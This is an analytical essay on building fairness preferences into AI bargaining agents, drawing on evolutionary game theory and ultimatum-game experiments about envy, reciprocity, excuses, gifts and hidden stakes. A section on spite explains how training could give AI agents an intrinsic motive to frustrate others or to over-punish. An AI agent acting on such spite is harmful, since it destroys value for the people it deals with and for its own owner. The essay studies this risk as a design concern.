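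Strict AI responders, which refuse anything below half, did much more to make people fair than AI proposers that always offer half. At a selection intensity of 0.1, where copying is nearly random, a single strict responder was enough to make both groups of people fair. At an intensity of 100, where people almost always copy higher earners, about 58 were needed, and generous proposers had no effect, however many there were. Strict responders make low offers fail, whereas generous proposers give half to everyone, including people who would have accepted a tenth, and so give nobody a reason to insist on more.

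Song and colleagues then tried a proposer that predicts the responder's threshold and offers half to anyone who would refuse less, and a tenth to everyone else. People who insist on fair offers now earn more than people who don't, so insisting spreads, and human proposers then have to make fair offers too. At the highest selection intensity, about 8 of these proposers were enough for this. A strategic partner that could read responders' thresholds would treat them the same way, offering the lenient ones a tenth because it knows they are lenient.

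The exact counts may not be reliable. With 58 strict AI responders and 100 lenient people, a low offer succeeds 100 times out of 158 and earns the proposer 0.9 each time, for an average of 0.57. A fair offer earns 0.5. On these payoffs, proposers have a reason to become fair only when there are more than 80 strict responders, and it isn't clear why the population would shift toward fair offers at 58. By the same calculation, insisting on fair offers becomes advantageous at 25 discriminating proposers, not 8. Both sets of counts rank the designs in the same order, so the comparison between designs is more reliable than the counts themselves.

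The discriminating proposer's success also depends more on the circumstances. It produced lasting fairness in about 50 percent of the settings that Song and colleagues tried, compared with about 88 percent for the unconditional agents. The comparison is slightly uneven because the unconditional trials included mixtures of generous proposers and strict responders, while the discriminating proposers worked alone. Song and colleagues also assume that these proposers know every threshold perfectly.

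Strict responders do not do especially well. Each time one refuses a low offer, it gives up a tenth of the stakes, which a lenient responder would accept. When proposers eventually become fair, both get half. As long as proposers can't tell the two apart, both benefit from strictness, but only the strict responders give anything up for it. Song and colleagues measured how far fairness spread among people, but a company deploying a bargaining agent may care more about what its own agent earns.

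### Whether partners can see the commitment

The main objection to this view is that a commitment deters a partner only if the partner knows about it. In a large population with hidden preferences, the agent's α has no effect on the offers it receives, so its envy only makes it turn down money that a selfish agent would accept.

In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied societies whose members form many small subgroups and can't observe each other's preferences. They showed that in essentially any standard environment, a selfish population resists small numbers of newcomers with other preferences. In a large set of environments, selfish preferences take over from any starting point.

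Ely and Yilankaya's *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* reaches the related conclusion that if selection depends only on the material results of people's actions, the population's overall play must be an equilibrium in material payoffs. This rules out the guilty agent's promise in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that cooperates after its partner has cooperated could earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting. The envious agent's threat can still be part of an equilibrium. If every proposer offers half and every responder refuses less, nobody can gain by acting differently, since no one ever has to refuse. But players who would accept anything can slowly spread and weaken the threat, which is how fairness collapsed when Huck and Oechssler let evolution act on fixed strategies.

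Huck and Oechssler's main result relies on small groups, so it doesn't contradict these findings. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, conclude from the literature that evolution favours pure material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that players with a rare new preference almost never meet each other. A bargaining agent that deals with thousands of strangers who know nothing about it comes close to satisfying both conditions.

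Evidence from people suggests that refusing low offers has had some benefit for those who do it. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, compared several evolutionary models with laboratory results. Some models explain refusals as mistakes that selection is slow to remove because responders lose little by them. A responder who turns down one dollar out of ten loses one dollar, while a proposer who offers one dollar when two would have been accepted loses eight. These models predict that most people would accept almost anything and that each higher minimum would be rarer than the one below it, but experiments don't find this pattern. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that an adequate model needs some way for responders to gain by refusing. In one candidate, proposers sometimes find out how little a responder will accept, and those known to accept little get lower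 offers. This evidence is about how human tastes may have evolved, and it supports the commitment view only where partners can find out how little an agent will accept.

Song and colleagues expect AI systems to infer people's thresholds from past behaviour, reputation scores and other clues, and cite language models' growing ability to work out what others are thinking. Macé and colleagues are more doubtful that partners can infer an AI agent's preferences. They note that other agents may not know what shaped those preferences, or may have made commitments that don't depend on them.

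A visible sign of fairness also has to be hard to fake, or selfish agents can display it, attract cooperation and then defect. Heller and Mohlin built a model in which the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences. Each player has a set of preferences and a level of sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two players meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. If neither deceives the other, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium based on them.

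In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is stable in this model only if deceiving people loses a player more points than it gains. A player who deceives a cooperator gets 5 points rather than 3, a gain of 2. If the extra sophistication needed to deceive takes away 0.5 points a game and deception works 20 percent of the time, the player gives up 2.5 points for each success, so deceivers cannot displace honest cooperators. If deception works half the time, the player gives up only 1 point for each success, so deceivers can invade and no state is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods when deceivers are common.

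They also relaxed the assumption that undeceived players always see each other's preferences. If players sometimes fail to see them, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is no longer stable, however much players give up to deceive. This seriously weakens the case for guilt as a promise, because no real partner can read an agent perfectly every time.

These models usually cover one game at a time, and an agent that plays a mixture of games with the same preferences may fare differently. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton add in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that the indirect approach usually requires players to choose an equilibrium that fits their preferences, which artificially restricts their strategies. Learning agents don't have to choose such an equilibrium. The models are better for showing what a commitment needs to work than for predicting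 how a particular trained agent will do.

### When envy becomes spite

Even a commitment that partners can see has a cost. The envy term makes an agent refuse bad offers because it makes the agent willing to pay to reduce the partner's payoff. Suppose the agent is behind, and can give up one dollar to reduce the partner's payoff by d dollars. Its own payoff falls by 1 and the gap shrinks by d − 1, so its score changes by

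−1 + α(d − 1)

This is positive if d is greater than (1 + α)/α. With α = 1, the agent will pay a dollar to destroy more than two dollars of the partner's money. With α = 5, it will pay a dollar to destroy more than $1.20. Refusing an offer is the same kind of trade, because the agent gives up its share s to destroy the partner's share 1 − s. Setting (1 − s)/s equal to (1 + α)/α gives the acceptance threshold again. A designer who raises α to raise the threshold therefore also makes the agent more willing to do harm in other situations.

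Some of that harm has no deterrent value. Suppose an agent with α = 1 can make a deal that brings its owner 30 dollars and the partner 70, and neither side can change the division. Accepting scores 30 − 40 = −10, so the agent refuses, and the two sides lose the 100 dollars. The partner couldn't have offered a better split, so the refusal doesn't teach it to make fairer offers. The fines in Harvest were wasteful too, but they got the other agents to eat more slowly.

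Macé and colleagues define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. Their definition includes a general wish to harm, vengefulness towards those who seem to have done wrong, and hostility to particular groups. An envy term fits this definition fairly well when the agent is behind, because the agent then values the partner's loss for its own sake. Unlike general spite, this motivation stops once the two are level.

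The worry is that spite makes conflict more attractive. When a fight destroys resources on both sides, a spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as partial compensation for its own. It also values winning more, because the loser ends up with less. Both effects make it more willing to risk a fight instead of settling. Macé and colleagues are mainly concerned with conflicts between very powerful AI systems, where the losses could be catastrophic, but the same reasoning applies to a failed sale.

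They also describe several ways training could produce spite without anyone adding an envy term. Spite might survive because it works as a commitment that makes other agents concede. It might also come from rewarding agents for their rank. If only the highest scorer in a group passes to the next round, harming the others is as useful as earning points, which is how the vengeful player did well in Huck and Oechssler's group of ten. An agent that learns from human examples could also learn spite from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing.

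Effective threats create a further problem. If every agent in training cooperates to avoid a very harsh punishment, no agent ever carries the punishment out, so training never penalises its harshness. The first real defection, which may be an accident, could then trigger a punishment far more damaging than deterrence required.

Macé and colleagues want agents to be able to punish in order to deter, without valuing the harm itself. They accept that making agents less spiteful could backfire, because competitors might offer worse deals to an agent they think is less willing to fight. They expect this effect to be small, largely because other agents may not know how spiteful a particular agent is or may not respond to it. But an envy term would also be less useful as protection if partners can't see it. An agent that gives it up then loses little bargaining power and stops refusing deals that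 would have left its owner better off.

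## The view that fairness should respond to conduct, not to outcomes

An agent with an envy term refuses a 30–70 deal even if the partner has nothing better to offer. An agent with a guilt term shares its higher payoff even with a partner who has been idling. According to the third view, both mistakes happen because the Fehr–Schmidt formula penalizes the gap between two payoffs regardless of what caused it. The agent therefore responds the same way to a partner who cheated and one who had no choice. An agent with conditional fairness, or reciprocity, would treat partners according to how they have treated it. It would need a way to score how kind a partner has been.

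### Kindness multiplied by response

Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*, sets out the method that Rabin proposed in 1993. Take the highest and lowest payoffs that the partner could have given the agent, leaving out options that would be worse for both. The midpoint counts as fair. The partner's kindness is the amount by which it exceeded or missed that midpoint, divided by the full range of payoffs it could have given. In the prisoner's dilemma, this comes to +1/2 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting. The same method scores the agent's kindness to its partner, and the agent then maximizes

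U = own payoff + partner's kindness × (1 + agent's kindness)

Because of the multiplication, the agent reciprocates, gaining by being kind when its partner's kindness is positive and by being unkind when it is negative. Suppose each point in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 10 cents and payoffs are in dollars. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 0.30 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.05 and defecting scores 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Against a defector, cooperating scores −0.75 and defecting scores −0.15. So the agent matches its partner, as the Fehr–Schmidt agent does. But if the partner could only cooperate, its kindness is zero and the agent defects.

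This agent cooperates with a cooperator only when each point is worth less than 25 cents. At a dollar a point, defecting on a cooperator scores 5.25 and cooperating scores 3.75, because the payoffs have grown tenfold and the kindness scores haven't changed. Below 25 cents, two such agents cooperate if they expect cooperation and defect if they expect defection. Bicchieri objects that the model doesn't limit what players may believe, so it can't predict which of these will happen.

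Falk and Fischbacher's model of 2006 combines reciprocity with some concern for equal outcomes. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006), in *Reciprocity*, give its structure, which for a single decision by the agent comes to

U = own payoff + ρ × partner's kindness × effect of the agent's response on the partner's payoff

Kindness here is the agent's expected payoff minus the partner's, multiplied by an intention factor. The factor is 1 if the partner left the agent behind when it could have given more without falling behind itself, or put the agent level or ahead when it could have given less. If the partner had no such choice, the factor can fall as low as ε, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's concern for equality itself. Only deliberate treatment counts when ε is 0, and intentions make no difference when ε is 1.

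Suppose the stakes are 1, the agent has ρ = 1, and the partner offers 0.2 when it could have offered half. If the partner expects the agent to accept, the partner's kindness is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Refusing lowers the partner's payoff by 0.8, so refusing scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, while accepting scores 0.2. But the agent doesn't always refuse, because a partner who expects a refusal also expects a smaller lead over the agent, which makes the offer less unkind. When expectations are correct, the agent accepts this offer about 42 percent of the time and always accepts offers above 29 percent of the stakes. If the partner had no alternative and ε is 0, the agent always accepts.

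The reciprocity term multiplies two amounts of money, so doubling the stakes quadruples it. A designer would have to rescale ρ for each game, or the agent would become far more vengeful as the stakes rose.

### The same offer with different alternatives

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested whether people judge an offer by its alternatives. Their proposers had only two options in each of four small ultimatum games. One option was always to keep 8 and offer 2. Bicchieri reports how often responders refused it in three of the games:

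| Proposer's other option | Responders who refused the 2 |
|---|---|
| Keep 5, offer 5 | 44% |
| Keep 2, offer 8 | 27% |
| Keep 10, offer nothing | 9% |

In the fourth game, both options were 8–2, and the refusal rate fell between the highest and lowest of these.

A Fehr–Schmidt responder with a given α would refuse the 2 in all four games or in none. Real responders refused most often when the proposer had passed up an even split. Their refusal rate of 44 percent was enough to deter greed, since choosing 8–2 then earned a proposer about 4.4 on average, compared with 5 for an even split that the responder accepted. When the other option was 2–8, choosing 8–2 still paid very well, but proposers could hardly have been expected to give up so much.

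The Falk–Fischbacher formula accounts for the largest difference in refusal rates but not for a smaller one. Its intention factor is 1 when the proposer could have split evenly and ε in the other three games, so refusals should be equally common in those three. But they were three times as common when the proposer's alternative was 2–8 as when it was 10–0. Bicchieri attributes this to people applying different norms. In her account, nobody expects a proposer to take 2 and hand over 8, and people often settle such conflicts by tossing a coin. In the 10–0 game, an offer of 2 looks generous because the proposer could have kept everything.

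### Which kinds of fairness survive

Reciprocity could protect an agent in one setting and be useless or harmful in another. Güth and Napel (2005) tested ordinary inequality aversion across two settings in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, using the indirect evolutionary approach, in which material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Pairs meet at random to play either a dictator game or an ultimatum game. Each player is equally likely to take either role, and both can see how much the other dislikes inequality.

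In the dictator game, players who dislike inequality enough give half the stakes, and the rest give nothing. When the two types meet, the generous player keeps half as dictator and gets nothing as recipient, for an average of 1/4, while the selfish player averages 3/4. Generosity therefore dies out, although an aversion to inequality too weak to affect anyone's behaviour can persist.

In the ultimatum game, inequality aversion gets a responder better offers, because proposers can see what the responder would refuse. But the same player may offer more than necessary when it is the proposer. Güth and Napel tried two versions of the proposer's preferences. In the first, each extra dollar of inequality bothers a proposer less than the one before. Beyond a certain level of aversion, a player switches to offering an even split as proposer but gets only slightly better offers as responder, so the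 population settles at that level, with offers of 25 percent. In the second version, each extra dollar bothers a proposer more than the one before, and offers rise to half.

When players face both the dictator game and the ultimatum game and can apply a different level of aversion to each, they give nothing as dictators and still offer between a quarter and half in the ultimatum game. If they must apply the same level to both, the first version gives the same result as before, because the aversion that survives in the ultimatum game is too weak to make a dictator give.

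In the second version, behavior depends on how often each game is played. When ultimatum games make up at most about 80.5 percent of encounters, dictators give nothing and proposers offer 41 percent of the stakes. Above that share, both amounts rise, and the dictators' gifts rise quickly. By Güth and Napel's formula, when 83 percent of encounters are ultimatum games, players give away 25 percent as dictators and offer 47 percent as proposers. Their generosity as dictators is a side effect of the toughness that gets them good offers as responders.

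If envy (aversion to being behind) and guilt (aversion to being ahead) can evolve separately, this side effect disappears. Envy grows and guilt shrinks until it has no influence. This is close to the setting that worked best in the apple games, α = 5 and β = 0.05. Güth and Napel also added an ultimatum game with a third player who can neither propose nor refuse. In the long run, the proposer and responder split the money evenly and the third player gets nothing. Selection protects the agent's own payoff here, but it makes the agent fair only to players who can refuse, which may be far from what its designer wanted.

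Berninghaus and colleagues put the Falk–Fischbacher preferences through the same two games. In the ultimatum game, a higher ρ always brings better offers when two players are similar, so ρ rises to the highest value the model allows. The value of ε makes no difference, because every choice in that game is deliberate. In the dictator game, the recipient does nothing, so there is no conduct to reciprocate and only ε can make a dictator give. The dictator offers

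½ × (1 − 1/(ερ))

if ερ is above 1, and nothing otherwise. Players whose ερ is above 1 lose money to players who give nothing.

In a mixture of the games, the surviving players therefore have a very high ρ and an ε close to zero. They split almost evenly in the ultimatum game and keep everything in the dictator game. Unlike Güth and Napel's players, they don't need separate preferences for the two games, because reciprocity has no effect when the other player has no move.

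The result changes if players can't lose their concern for equality altogether. With a floor of 0.25 on ε, and as long as ultimatum games are not too dominant, ρ settles at 4. Proposers then offer 41 percent and dictators still give nothing. Only when ultimatum games make up somewhere around 85 percent of encounters or more do players end up splitting evenly in both games. (The exact share depends on the floor.)

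These results support the third view in one respect, since an agent that reciprocates can be a tough responder without becoming a dictator who gives money away to anyone with less. But both papers rely on players seeing each other's preferences at least some of the time, and Güth and Napel accept that fully private preferences would change their conclusions. Neither paper includes partners who fake good conduct.

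### Excuses

An agent that responds to conduct has to decide whether a partner had a choice, and a strategic partner wants it to think there was none. Bicchieri notes that experienced bargainers can get people to accept much less than an equal share by credibly blaming circumstances. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, similarly explain that politicians and business leaders often say "there is no alternative" because people can't blame a decision-maker for taking the only available option.

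They also measured how much difference such an excuse could make. Two players started with 12 points each. The first could take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, and the experimenter tripled gifts. The second could then reward the first, point for point, or spend points to punish it, with each point spent destroying three of the first player's. In one treatment the first player chose its own move, and in the other the experimenter chose it by rolling dice in front of the second player, with odds matching people's choices in an earlier experiment.

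The second players (33 in the first treatment and 23 in the other) said how they would respond to every possible move. The table shows the first player's average gain or loss once that response is included.

| First player's move | Result if chosen | Result if set by dice |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −2.1 | +4.6 |
| Takes 3 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Neither gives nor takes | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Gives 1 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
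| Gives 3 | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| Gives 6 | +0.6 | −4.6 |

Players lost points when they deliberately took any amount from 1 to 6 points, but gained points when dice determined that they took the same amount. A player who could pass off a deliberate theft of 6 points as bad luck would therefore be nearly 7 points better off. Reciprocity does protect the agent, but only if the agent knows who made the decision.

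A partner can also leave its own conduct alone and change the agent's idea of what is fair. In Bicchieri's model, people dislike falling short of a norm that depends on the situation, and a responder's acceptance threshold is

kN / (1 + k)

where N is the amount the norm entitles it to and k is its sensitivity to the norm. With ten dollars at stake, k = 2 and N = 5, the threshold is $3.33, the same as for a Fehr–Schmidt agent with α = 1. If the partner persuades the agent that 3 dollars would be fair, the threshold drops to $2.

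Experiments by Hoffman and colleagues, which Bicchieri describes, suggest that people will accept less from someone who seems entitled to a larger share. The experimenters chose the proposers by quiz score or at random, and in some sessions called the proposers "sellers" and the responders "buyers". Proposers who had earned the role in the quiz or were called sellers offered less than usual, but responders didn't reject their offers more often.

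One reply is to put the burden of proof on the partner. The agent could reject excuses it can't check, and consult market prices or past deals before accepting a new idea of what is fair. It would then lose some deals with honest partners who can't prove that they have nothing better to offer. The envy term causes the same kind of loss, though this one would be smaller if many partners can show their alternatives.

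### Buying favours with gifts

A partner can try to exploit an agent that returns kindness by giving it something small and then asking for something larger. Suppose a partner gives the agent a dollar and then asks for a favour that costs the agent 5 dollars and is worth 20 to the partner. If the agent believes the gift is sincere and returns every kindness, the partner gains 19 dollars overall. The agent loses 4, whereas a selfish agent would have kept the dollar and refused the favour.

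A very small gift may be enough to buy favours. Rabin's kindness score measures a gift as a fraction of what the partner could have given, so a cent gets the top score if the partner appears unable to give more. A partner who wants to buy favours cheaply therefore has an incentive to hide how much it could have given.

A gift is less likely to win a favour from the Falk–Fischbacher agent, because this agent compares both sides' final payoffs, including the effect of its own response. If it expects to do the 20-dollar favour, it expects to lose 4 dollars overall and the partner to gain 19, so it treats the gift as unkind and does not return it. If it expects to refuse, it expects to gain a dollar and the partner to lose one, so it treats the gift as kind and worth returning. With correct expectations, the agent does the favour only some of the time, and never more than 8 percent of the time,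 however high its ρ. At 8 percent, both sides gain 60 cents on average. More generally, this agent gives up some of its own payoff to help a partner only when it expects to finish ahead of that partner.

That safeguard fails if the agent underestimates what the favour is worth to the partner. If it thinks the partner gains only 3 dollars, it may do the favour up to 25 percent of the time. At that rate it loses 25 cents on average and the partner gains 4 dollars. So partners who hide their payoffs are still a problem under reciprocity, though the agent now has to receive something before it gives anything away.

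Givers in the dice experiment didn't exploit anyone. They roughly broke even, while recipients kept most of the gain. A gift of 6 points gave the recipient 18, of which about 6.5 went back to the giver. But the experimenter supplied most of those 18 points by tripling the gift, and rewards were worth no more to the giver than the recipient gave up. A partner would gain more from gifts if it could ask for favours that benefit it much more than they burden the agent.

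A designer could also stop the agent from returning favours while keeping its willingness to punish. Some people behave this way. Of the second players responding to a deliberate choice, 15 percent only punished, while 40 percent both rewarded and punished and 21 percent only rewarded. A partner can't use gifts to win favours from an agent that only punishes, but it also can't rely on guilt to make the agent return cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma where the partner moves first, both would therefore get 1 point instead of 3. A less drastic limit would let the agent return favours only up to the value of what it received.

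### Retaliating by mistake

An agent can also punish an accident as if it were deliberate. Suppose two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and each copies the other's last move. They earn 3 points each per round until one of them defects by mistake. After that they take turns defecting, for an average of 2.5, and another mistake can lead them into constant defection at 1 point each. Over a long game, even rare mistakes make all four outcomes equally common, so each agent averages 2.25 points, a quarter less than it could have earned, even though neither is exploiting the other.

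The usual remedy is to forgive some defections, but a strategic partner may take advantage of that. The partner described at the start, who cooperated twice and then defected, averaged about 3.7 points a round against an agent that always forgave it. If the agent forgives each defection with a probability of 25 percent, that pattern earns only about 2.9, as does defecting every other round. Defecting all the time earns 2. Steady cooperation earns 3, so the partner does best by cooperating. Two agents that forgive at this rate also recover from mistakes, usually within a few rounds.

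The safe amount of forgiveness depends on the payoffs. If the agent forgives with probability g, a partner who defects every other round averages (5 + 3g)/2, which is below 3 only if g is less than a third. If a lone defector earned 6 points instead of 5, the same partner would average 3 even against an agent that never forgave, so any forgiveness would make defecting profitable.

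## Can a partner hide the stakes and only appear fair?

An agent that rewards good conduct or refuses bad offers can judge them only by the information it has. An agent with α = 1 refuses 2 dollars out of 10, but if its partner persuades it that only 4 dollars are at stake, the same 2 dollars look like an even split. Since the early 1990s, economists have tested how people behave in this situation by telling only one of two bargainers the stakes.

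### How much of an offer is caution

A proposer may offer half because it likes equality or because it expects the responder to reject a smaller offer, whereas a dictator has only the first reason, since its offer can't be rejected. In *Generosity, Greed and Gambling*, Klempt and Pull (2009) compared the ultimatum game, the dictator game and the yes-no game, in which the responder must accept or reject the offer without seeing it. A low offer in the yes-no game is therefore no more likely to be rejected than a generous one. Thirty-two proposers played each game, and each chose how to divide 8 euros and how to divide 20. One of the two sums was then picked at random, and the responder didn't know which. The table gives the average offer as a share of the stakes.

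| Game | 8 euros at stake | 20 euros at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 27% | 22% |
| Yes-no | 25% | 20% |
| Ultimatum | 43% | 33% |

Offers in the yes-no game were about as low as in the dictator game, so the right to refuse raises offers only if the responder can use it against a low one. By this measure, a little over a third of the average ultimatum offer was a precaution against refusal. The rest wasn't all kindness, because the rules required every proposer to offer at least 1 euro. With 8 euros at stake, 41 percent of dictators gave only that minimum, compared with 9 percent of ultimatum proposers. The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers may be wider when responders know the stakes, since the responders here didn't, which gave proposers less reason to fear a refusal.

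Güth and Kocher report that proposers earn the most, after accounting for refusals, by offering about 40 to 50 percent. A selfish proposer who predicts responders well therefore makes much the same offer as a fair-minded one. An observer can tell the two apart by their offers only when the threat of refusal weakens.

### Offers that only look fair

The simplest way to weaken the threat is to hide the total from the responder. In Croson's *Information in Ultimatum Games* (1996), students divided $10. Proposers offered $4.50 on average when the responder knew the total, and $3.57 when the responder knew only the dollar amount offered.

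Croson also ran both versions with offers stated as percentages. A percentage shows the responder how fair an offer is, but not how much money it is. Hiding the total then made little difference to offers, which averaged about 42 percent for informed responders and 39 percent for uninformed ones. Responders who knew the total and received a percentage also refused more often than the others, and said afterwards that they would have held out for more. They could have worked out the same information from a dollar offer, so the format alone seems to have made them stricter.

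In Klempt and Pull's ultimatum game, 41 percent of proposers kept a clearly larger share of 20 euros than of 8. Only 12 percent of dictators and 9 percent of proposers in the yes-no game did the same, so larger stakes alone don't explain the difference. Klempt and Pull call this behaviour "hiding greed". The responder can't tell whether an offer of 4 euros is half of the small sum or a fifth of the large one. An offer of 8 euros or more reveals that the sum is 20 euros, because nobody could make it out of 8 euros and keep anything. Four responders apparently reasoned this way, accepting small offers that could have been a fair share of 8 euros but refusing some larger ones.

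A proposer can also choose the measure of fairness. Kim, Moser and Kagel (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, had people bargain over chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. A proposer with the more valuable chips would get three quarters of the money from an equal split of the chips. Players could regard either equal chips or equal money as fair, and proposers generally made offers based on the definition that favoured them. They may well have been sincere. In repeated ultimatum games in Japan and the United States, Buchan, Croson and Johnson, in *When Do Fair Beliefs Influence Bargaining Behavior?*, found that people's beliefs about fairness predicted their behaviour when those beliefs suited their own interests. What a partner sincerely says is fair may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do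 when fairness conflicts with its interests.

Calling an offer fair doesn't seem to help the proposer much. In two experiments in *Being Fair or Appearing Fair* (Pillutla and Murnighan, 1995), responders ignored proposers' claims of fairness but reacted to a third party's verdict. Proposers anticipated this and made fair-seeming offers only when responders knew the full amount or a third party labelled the offers. An outside assessor can evidently partly substitute for full information, provided that the partner doesn't control the assessor.

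### Which proposers take advantage

We can't tell from average offers whether everyone offers slightly less than a fair share or some people offer much less. In *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) had students make nine choices about how to divide payoffs between themselves and a stranger, and used these choices to class 65 students as prosocial and 38 as self-interested. All 103 then proposed a division of 100 chips, each worth 10 Dutch cents to the proposer and 5 to the recipient. An even split of the money would have given the recipient about 67 chips.

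When the recipient knew the exchange rates, self-interested proposers offered 57.9 chips on average and prosocial ones 59.1. When the recipient didn't know them, self-interested proposers offered only 43.5 chips, which reduced the recipient's share of the money from 41 to 28 percent. Prosocial proposers offered 55.6, a drop that could be due to chance. The two groups therefore looked almost identical to an informed recipient, and differed clearly only when the recipient couldn't check whether the offer was fair. The stakes were tiny, and the students learned only after making their offers that 15 of them would be paid, so the exact figures are less reliable than the contrast between the groups.

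Carpenter (2003), in *Is fairness used instrumentally?*, reached a similar conclusion with 120 students who bargained for real money over ten periods. He first measured their preferences with 24 paid choices, which classified 59 percent of them as egoists. The egoists imitated cooperative players when seeming greedy was costly, and made more aggressive offers when they expected others to accept.

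Carpenter also found that most refusals came from competitive and egoistic bargainers, and relatively few from people who preferred equal outcomes. This counts somewhat against the idea that fair-minded people defend the even split by punishing those who depart from it. It fits the Fehr–Schmidt formula quite well, because in that formula only envy, the dislike of being behind, leads to refusals. An agent trained to dislike being ahead, but not being behind, would give like the cooperative students but would not deter anyone from making unfair offers.

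### Buyers who pass as poorer ones

These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to compare the effects of informing each side. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2025), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, varied both sides' information within a single design. A buyer and a seller could trade one item, which was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30 to produce, each with a 50 percent chance. The buyer named a price, and the seller accepted or refused. The stakes were the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, which came to 40, 60 or 80 units.

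Buyers always knew their own value, and sellers always knew their own cost. In one treatment, neither side knew the other's figure. In two others, only one side did. In the fourth, both did, which made it an ordinary ultimatum game. Everyone knew who had been told what. The 374 participants, at the University of Pennsylvania and Stanford, played 30 rounds in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each round. The experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen round, at 50 cents a unit.

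Behaviour changed with experience, so Huang and colleagues concentrate on the last ten rounds. They measure inequality as the buyer's lead over the seller, as a percentage of the stakes. They count it as zero if the seller refused or came out ahead.

| Who knew the stakes | Inequality | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.2 | 49.2% | 39.0% | 11.8% |
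| Seller only | 20.1 | 53.8% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Buyer only | 20.6 | 54.9% | 34.5% | 10.6% |
| Neither | 25.0 | 54.2% | 31.9% | 13.9% |

Inequality doubled when either side lost its information and rose by almost 150 percent when both did. Sellers who couldn't see the stakes traded about as often as before, but on worse terms, instead of becoming suspicious and refusing more deals.

Most of the change in offers came from buyers with the higher value. When buyers knew the seller's cost, those with a value of 90 offered 6.8 units less to a seller who couldn't see that value than to one who could. Buyers with a value of 70 lowered their offers only slightly. The two groups' average offers ended up close together, as one would expect if the high-value buyers were passing themselves off as low-value ones. They could do this without saying anything false, by offering what a low-value buyer would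 have offered.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula gives a rough estimate of how much a buyer gains from such a disguise. A seller with α = 1 insists on at least a third of the stakes. If its cost is 10, it accepts 36.67 units or more from a buyer whose value it knows to be 90, but 30 or more if it thinks the value is 70. A buyer who makes the seller believe its value is 70 instead of 90 would therefore save 6.67 units, and the saving is the same when the cost is 30. This is close to the 6.8 units in the experiment, though partly by luck, since real buyers don't face a single known α and most don't offer the bare minimum.

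The formula is much worse at explaining why sellers tolerate it. With α = 1 and a cost of 10, a seller who knows that both values are equally likely and that both kinds of buyer name the same price would accept nothing below 33.33, halfway between the two thresholds. High-value buyers would then pay 3.33 less than under full information and low-value buyers 3.33 more, so sellers as a group would lose nothing. In the experiment, low-value buyers didn't pay more, and sellers lost. Huang and colleagues found that the formula's predictions for all four treatments matched the observed shifts poorly, as did those of a model with purely selfish players.

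Part of the answer is that sellers too readily believed low offers came from low-value buyers. After the last round, Huang and colleagues paid sellers for accurate guesses about which offers had come from these buyers. When neither side knew the stakes, sellers considerably overestimated the chance that an offer between 25 and 45 units came from a low-value buyer. High-cost sellers made the same mistake about offers of 35 to 40 when only the buyer was informed. Buyers expected uninformed sellers to respond as if every buyer had the lower value.

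Huang and colleagues hypothesize that sellers wanted to believe the flattering story. Someone who dislikes unfair treatment can either turn down a low offer or decide that it isn't unfair, and the second option brings in money. People may instead care less about fairness when they know less, or different markets may develop different norms.

Among sellers who couldn't see the buyer's value, those with high costs were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer didn't know their cost. They apparently excused a buyer who might have thought the offer was fair. Kim and colleagues had likewise found, in bargaining over chips, that responders refused unequal splits of the money more often when the proposer had clearly intended them.

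As a result, buyers never profited from learning the seller's cost. They earned about 54 or 55 percent of the stakes in three treatments, but only 49 percent when both sides were informed. Sellers always did better with information than without it. A strategic partner facing an agent that excuses honest ignorance would therefore do better not to ask what a deal costs the agent, or at least to hide from the agent that it asked.

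### Lies and retribution

High-value buyers could mislead sellers just by naming a price. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) also let bargainers exchange messages, so they could lie outright. Each of 110 pairs played four ultimatum games over a computer network, for 27, 47, 25 and 13 dollars. A responder who refused an offer got 1 to 5 dollars instead of nothing. In some pairs the responder knew only that the stakes were between 10 and 50 dollars, and in some the proposer knew only that the responder would get between 1 and 8 dollars for refusing.

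Most people were honest, with proposers and responders each deceiving the other in about 14 percent of games. But 48 of the proposers' 60 deceptions were outright lies, compared with 23 of the responders' 61. Proposers also didn't take advantage of uninformed responders when the stakes were modest. They offered them less only in the 47-dollar game, about 38 or 39 percent compared with 45 percent for informed responders. A partner's record on small deals may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave on a large one.

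Uninformed responders made weaker threats and vaguer demands, which probably helped the proposers. But responders also benefited from keeping their own fallback secret. Proposers who knew it offered 41 percent on average, while those who never learned it offered 47 percent. An agent that reveals the worst terms it would accept gives up a similar advantage.

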